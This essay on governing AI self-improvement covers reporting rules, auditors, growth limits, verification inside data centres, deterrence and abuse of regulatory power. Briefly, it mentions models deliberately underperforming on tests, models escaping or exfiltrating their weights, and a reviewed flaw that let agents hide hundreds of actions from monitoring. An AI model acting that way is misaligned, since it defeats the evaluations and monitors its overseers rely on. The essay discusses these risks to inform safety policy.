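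Governments would start by requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their software is improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Companies would also report how they decide to use a new model more widely inside the company, and what goes wrong when they do.

Existing reporting laws either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. The voluntary scheme that Trump created in June has a similar gap. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the scheme as a process for sharing models with the government before public release, but a model may have been doing research for months by then.

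The numbers that AI companies report about themselves need checking, so Chan and colleagues suggest placing auditors inside some companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An auditor who attends meetings and reads internal messages may notice staff concerns that don't appear in the reported numbers. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators of this kind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, encourages similar steps across the industry, but Amodei warns that a single company going back on its commitments could endanger the public.

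Governments could also limit how fast AI capabilities grow. A limit of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the recent pace, would allow a one-point improvement about every 26 days. However, developers learn a model's exact score only after training it, so they would have to aim below the limit. A company could make a model score badly on purpose, or a model could do so itself, so regulators would need tests that are hard to fake.

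Other measures deal with emergencies. Labs could be required to run their automated researchers on networks with no connection to the outside world, so that a model couldn't escape or send out its weights. Data-centre operators and governments could agree in advance on how to halt particular AI research jobs without shutting down everything else. Control Room shows that this is technically possible within OpenAI, but OpenAI decides when to use it. A public version would need somebody outside the company with the authority to order a halt and enough information to know when to do so.

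### Where coding help becomes self-improvement

All these rules must distinguish the help AI may give its developers from prohibited self-improvement. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make training code faster, reads the changes and accepts them. This helps build the next model, so a law against any AI contribution to AI development would forbid it, along with most of the coding now done at frontier labs. The Beijing red line would allow it, and Khanna's ban probably would too, because a person understands the change and decides whether to use it.

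Now suppose the engineer asks a team of agents in the evening for a better mix of training data. The agents design and run 300 experiments overnight. The next morning, the engineer spends half an hour on their summary, about six seconds per experiment, and clicks "approve". A lab could make almost any automated process count as supervised by requiring a person's approval like this at the end.

A law could instead depend on whether the engineer actually evaluates results before approving them. Auditors could test this by occasionally planting a bad result among the good ones and seeing whether the engineer rejected it. If people approved nearly everything, including the bad results, the process would count as automated. The test would be a nuisance for researchers, but airports test their baggage screeners in a similar way, by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

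AI that supplies training material is harder to classify. Labs use models to write practice problems and grade the answers, and those grades shape the next model. Nobody asks the grader to improve itself, but a fault in it can still pass to the next model. A ban on all such work would also cover the AI tools that labs use to find and discourage dishonesty in their models. An exemption for safety research would be hard to keep narrow, because a grader that teaches a model to check its work makes the model both more honest and more capable.

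Amodei's waiting period avoids some of these arguments by using a date. On a strict reading, nobody could use a new model to build its successors until the wait was over, even for routine coding, though older models would remain available for everything. Inspectors wouldn't need to judge how much a person had contributed, but they would need to know when a model counts as new. A lab that improved the same model a little every week might never finish a "new" one, so the law would have to restart the waiting period whenever the improvements added up to a certain amount.

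Regulators could also require a named person to be responsible for every research job above a certain amount of compute. An engineer's request for faster code would fall far below the limit, while a million automated researchers would far exceed it, at least if the law counted all their jobs together. The rule would miss some clever small experiments and cover some harmless large ones. This seems tolerable because small discoveries have most of their effect when a lab uses them in a large training run, which needs its own approval.

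No single definition is likely to handle every case. The best candidate in 2026 is probably one that combines unrestricted use of AI for coding that people review, human responsibility for large jobs, and a waiting period before each new model is used in the research. All three concern what happens inside the lab, so they depend on someone being able to check.

### If China carried on

American opponents of a slowdown usually say that China would not do the same. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and would keep its lead. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He had also promised the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", but he seems to have been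 using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

A big lead makes slowing down safer, though, because the leader can wait without falling behind. Amodei therefore wants to combine limits at home with stronger controls on exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, an end to China's remote use of foreign data centres, and better protection against theft. If the United States were a year ahead, it could stop completely for 90 days four times before China caught up. Pausing after every new model would shrink the lead, so the plan works for long only if the controls keep China behind or China slows down too.

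Export controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese leaders could easily see a joint slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead, especially if American officials describe it that way. But they also have reason to fear a system that nobody can control, whoever builds it, and Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing red line. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, and the two countries set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline could help keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it is far less than an agreement to stop training.

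Smaller groups have made slightly more progress in written commitments. In November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI has separately promised to push for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

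Countries might also restrain each other through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, first with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and if necessary by bombing data centres. They called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

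The great advantage of this kind of deterrence is that it doesn't require trust, but governments do need to know what their rivals are doing. Everyone can see a missile launch, whereas a software-driven intelligence explosion might show few outward signs. A government might miss a real one, or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers. Threats also can't prevent a lab from losing control of its AI by accident while its government believes everything is going well.

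Chan and colleagues want governments to make clear whether and how they would deter a rival's push to automate AI research, and to rehearse such crises in war games. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, on both deterrence and ways to verify an agreement to go slower. Deterrence and verification could support each other, because a country that could show it was keeping to an agreed pace would give its rivals less reason to attack.

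### Checking inside a data centre

Governments can count large data centres from satellite images and estimate their electricity use, but they can't see what the chips are calculating. The same data centre might be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to run a hundred thousand automated researchers in the afternoon.

*Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that countries could eventually check compliance with such agreements in six largely independent ways. Some rely on security features built into AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as protected whistleblowers. Using several methods matters because a government that can fool one kind of device may not be able to stop every engineer from reporting a violation. But some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and some needs much tougher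 testing.

Inspectors could check a sample of computing jobs instead of all of them. Suppose the chips keep a reliable record of every job, and inspectors rerun 300 jobs at random to confirm it. If 1 per cent of the jobs break the rules, the inspectors have only about a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. If 0.1 per cent do, that chance rises to about 74 per cent. A cheat who ran only a few important secret jobs could therefore escape a small sample, and so could one who used unregistered chips.

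Useful experiments can also be very small. Each attempt in the TasteVal tests of research skill took 40 hours on a single chip, whereas Baker and colleagues were concerned with projects using thousands. No inspector will find every such experiment in a country the size of China or the United States. But training a frontier model still takes a huge number of chips for weeks, so inspectors are much more likely to catch the step that turns small discoveries into a more capable system. Better algorithms would gradually reduce the computing power needed for that step and make it easier to hide.

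The rules that are easiest to check tend to be the crudest. Inspectors could verify a limit on the number of chips in use fairly well, but the limit would delay medical research along with self-improvement. A rule based on whether a person or an AI thought of an experiment would target self-improvement more precisely, but no device attached to a chip could check it. An early agreement would probably have to use a crude rule, with exceptions for work that inspectors can examine closely.

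Monitoring is difficult even when a company cooperates. In a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't confirmed the repairs. Monitoring a government that was cheating would be harder, because it would try to stop reviewers from finding the kind of problems OpenAI wanted them to find.

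Agreements can still be useful if verification makes cheating slow, risky and likely to be detected before the cheater gains an advantage. An agreement to wait 90 days between models could survive a few hidden experiments, but inspectors enforcing a permanent ban on superintelligence would have to catch every serious attempt for as long as the ban lasted.

### The power to stop research

An agency that can stop dangerous research can also stop research for bad reasons. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government slowing AI research everywhere except at a company it favours. With a licensing system, it could do this quietly by requiring another six months of tests from one applicant and approving the other. The favoured company would then be alone at the frontier and indebted to the government.

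Under the Sanders and Casar bill, officials could seek to dissolve a company for building something whose definition experts would dispute. Such heavy penalties make sense if a violation could kill everyone, but they also let officials threaten a company with dissolution when it has merely annoyed them.

Legislators could reduce the danger by setting the same numerical limits for every developer, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and letting courts overturn its decisions quickly. An emergency order could expire after a couple of weeks unless a judge renewed it. The limits would have to bind government laboratories too. If the army could keep automating AI research while private companies waited, the law would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, and the army, which already has the most weapons, would control the results.

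Companies can also shape the rules in their own favour. In October, a draft AI safety bill written by Anthropic leaked, and safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Khanna says he based his own bill on conversations with safety organisations, including METR and Yudkowsky's institute, rather than on what AI executives asked for. That removes one conflict of interest, but whoever writes the rules will still need technical facts that only the companies have, at least until a law makes them report those facts.
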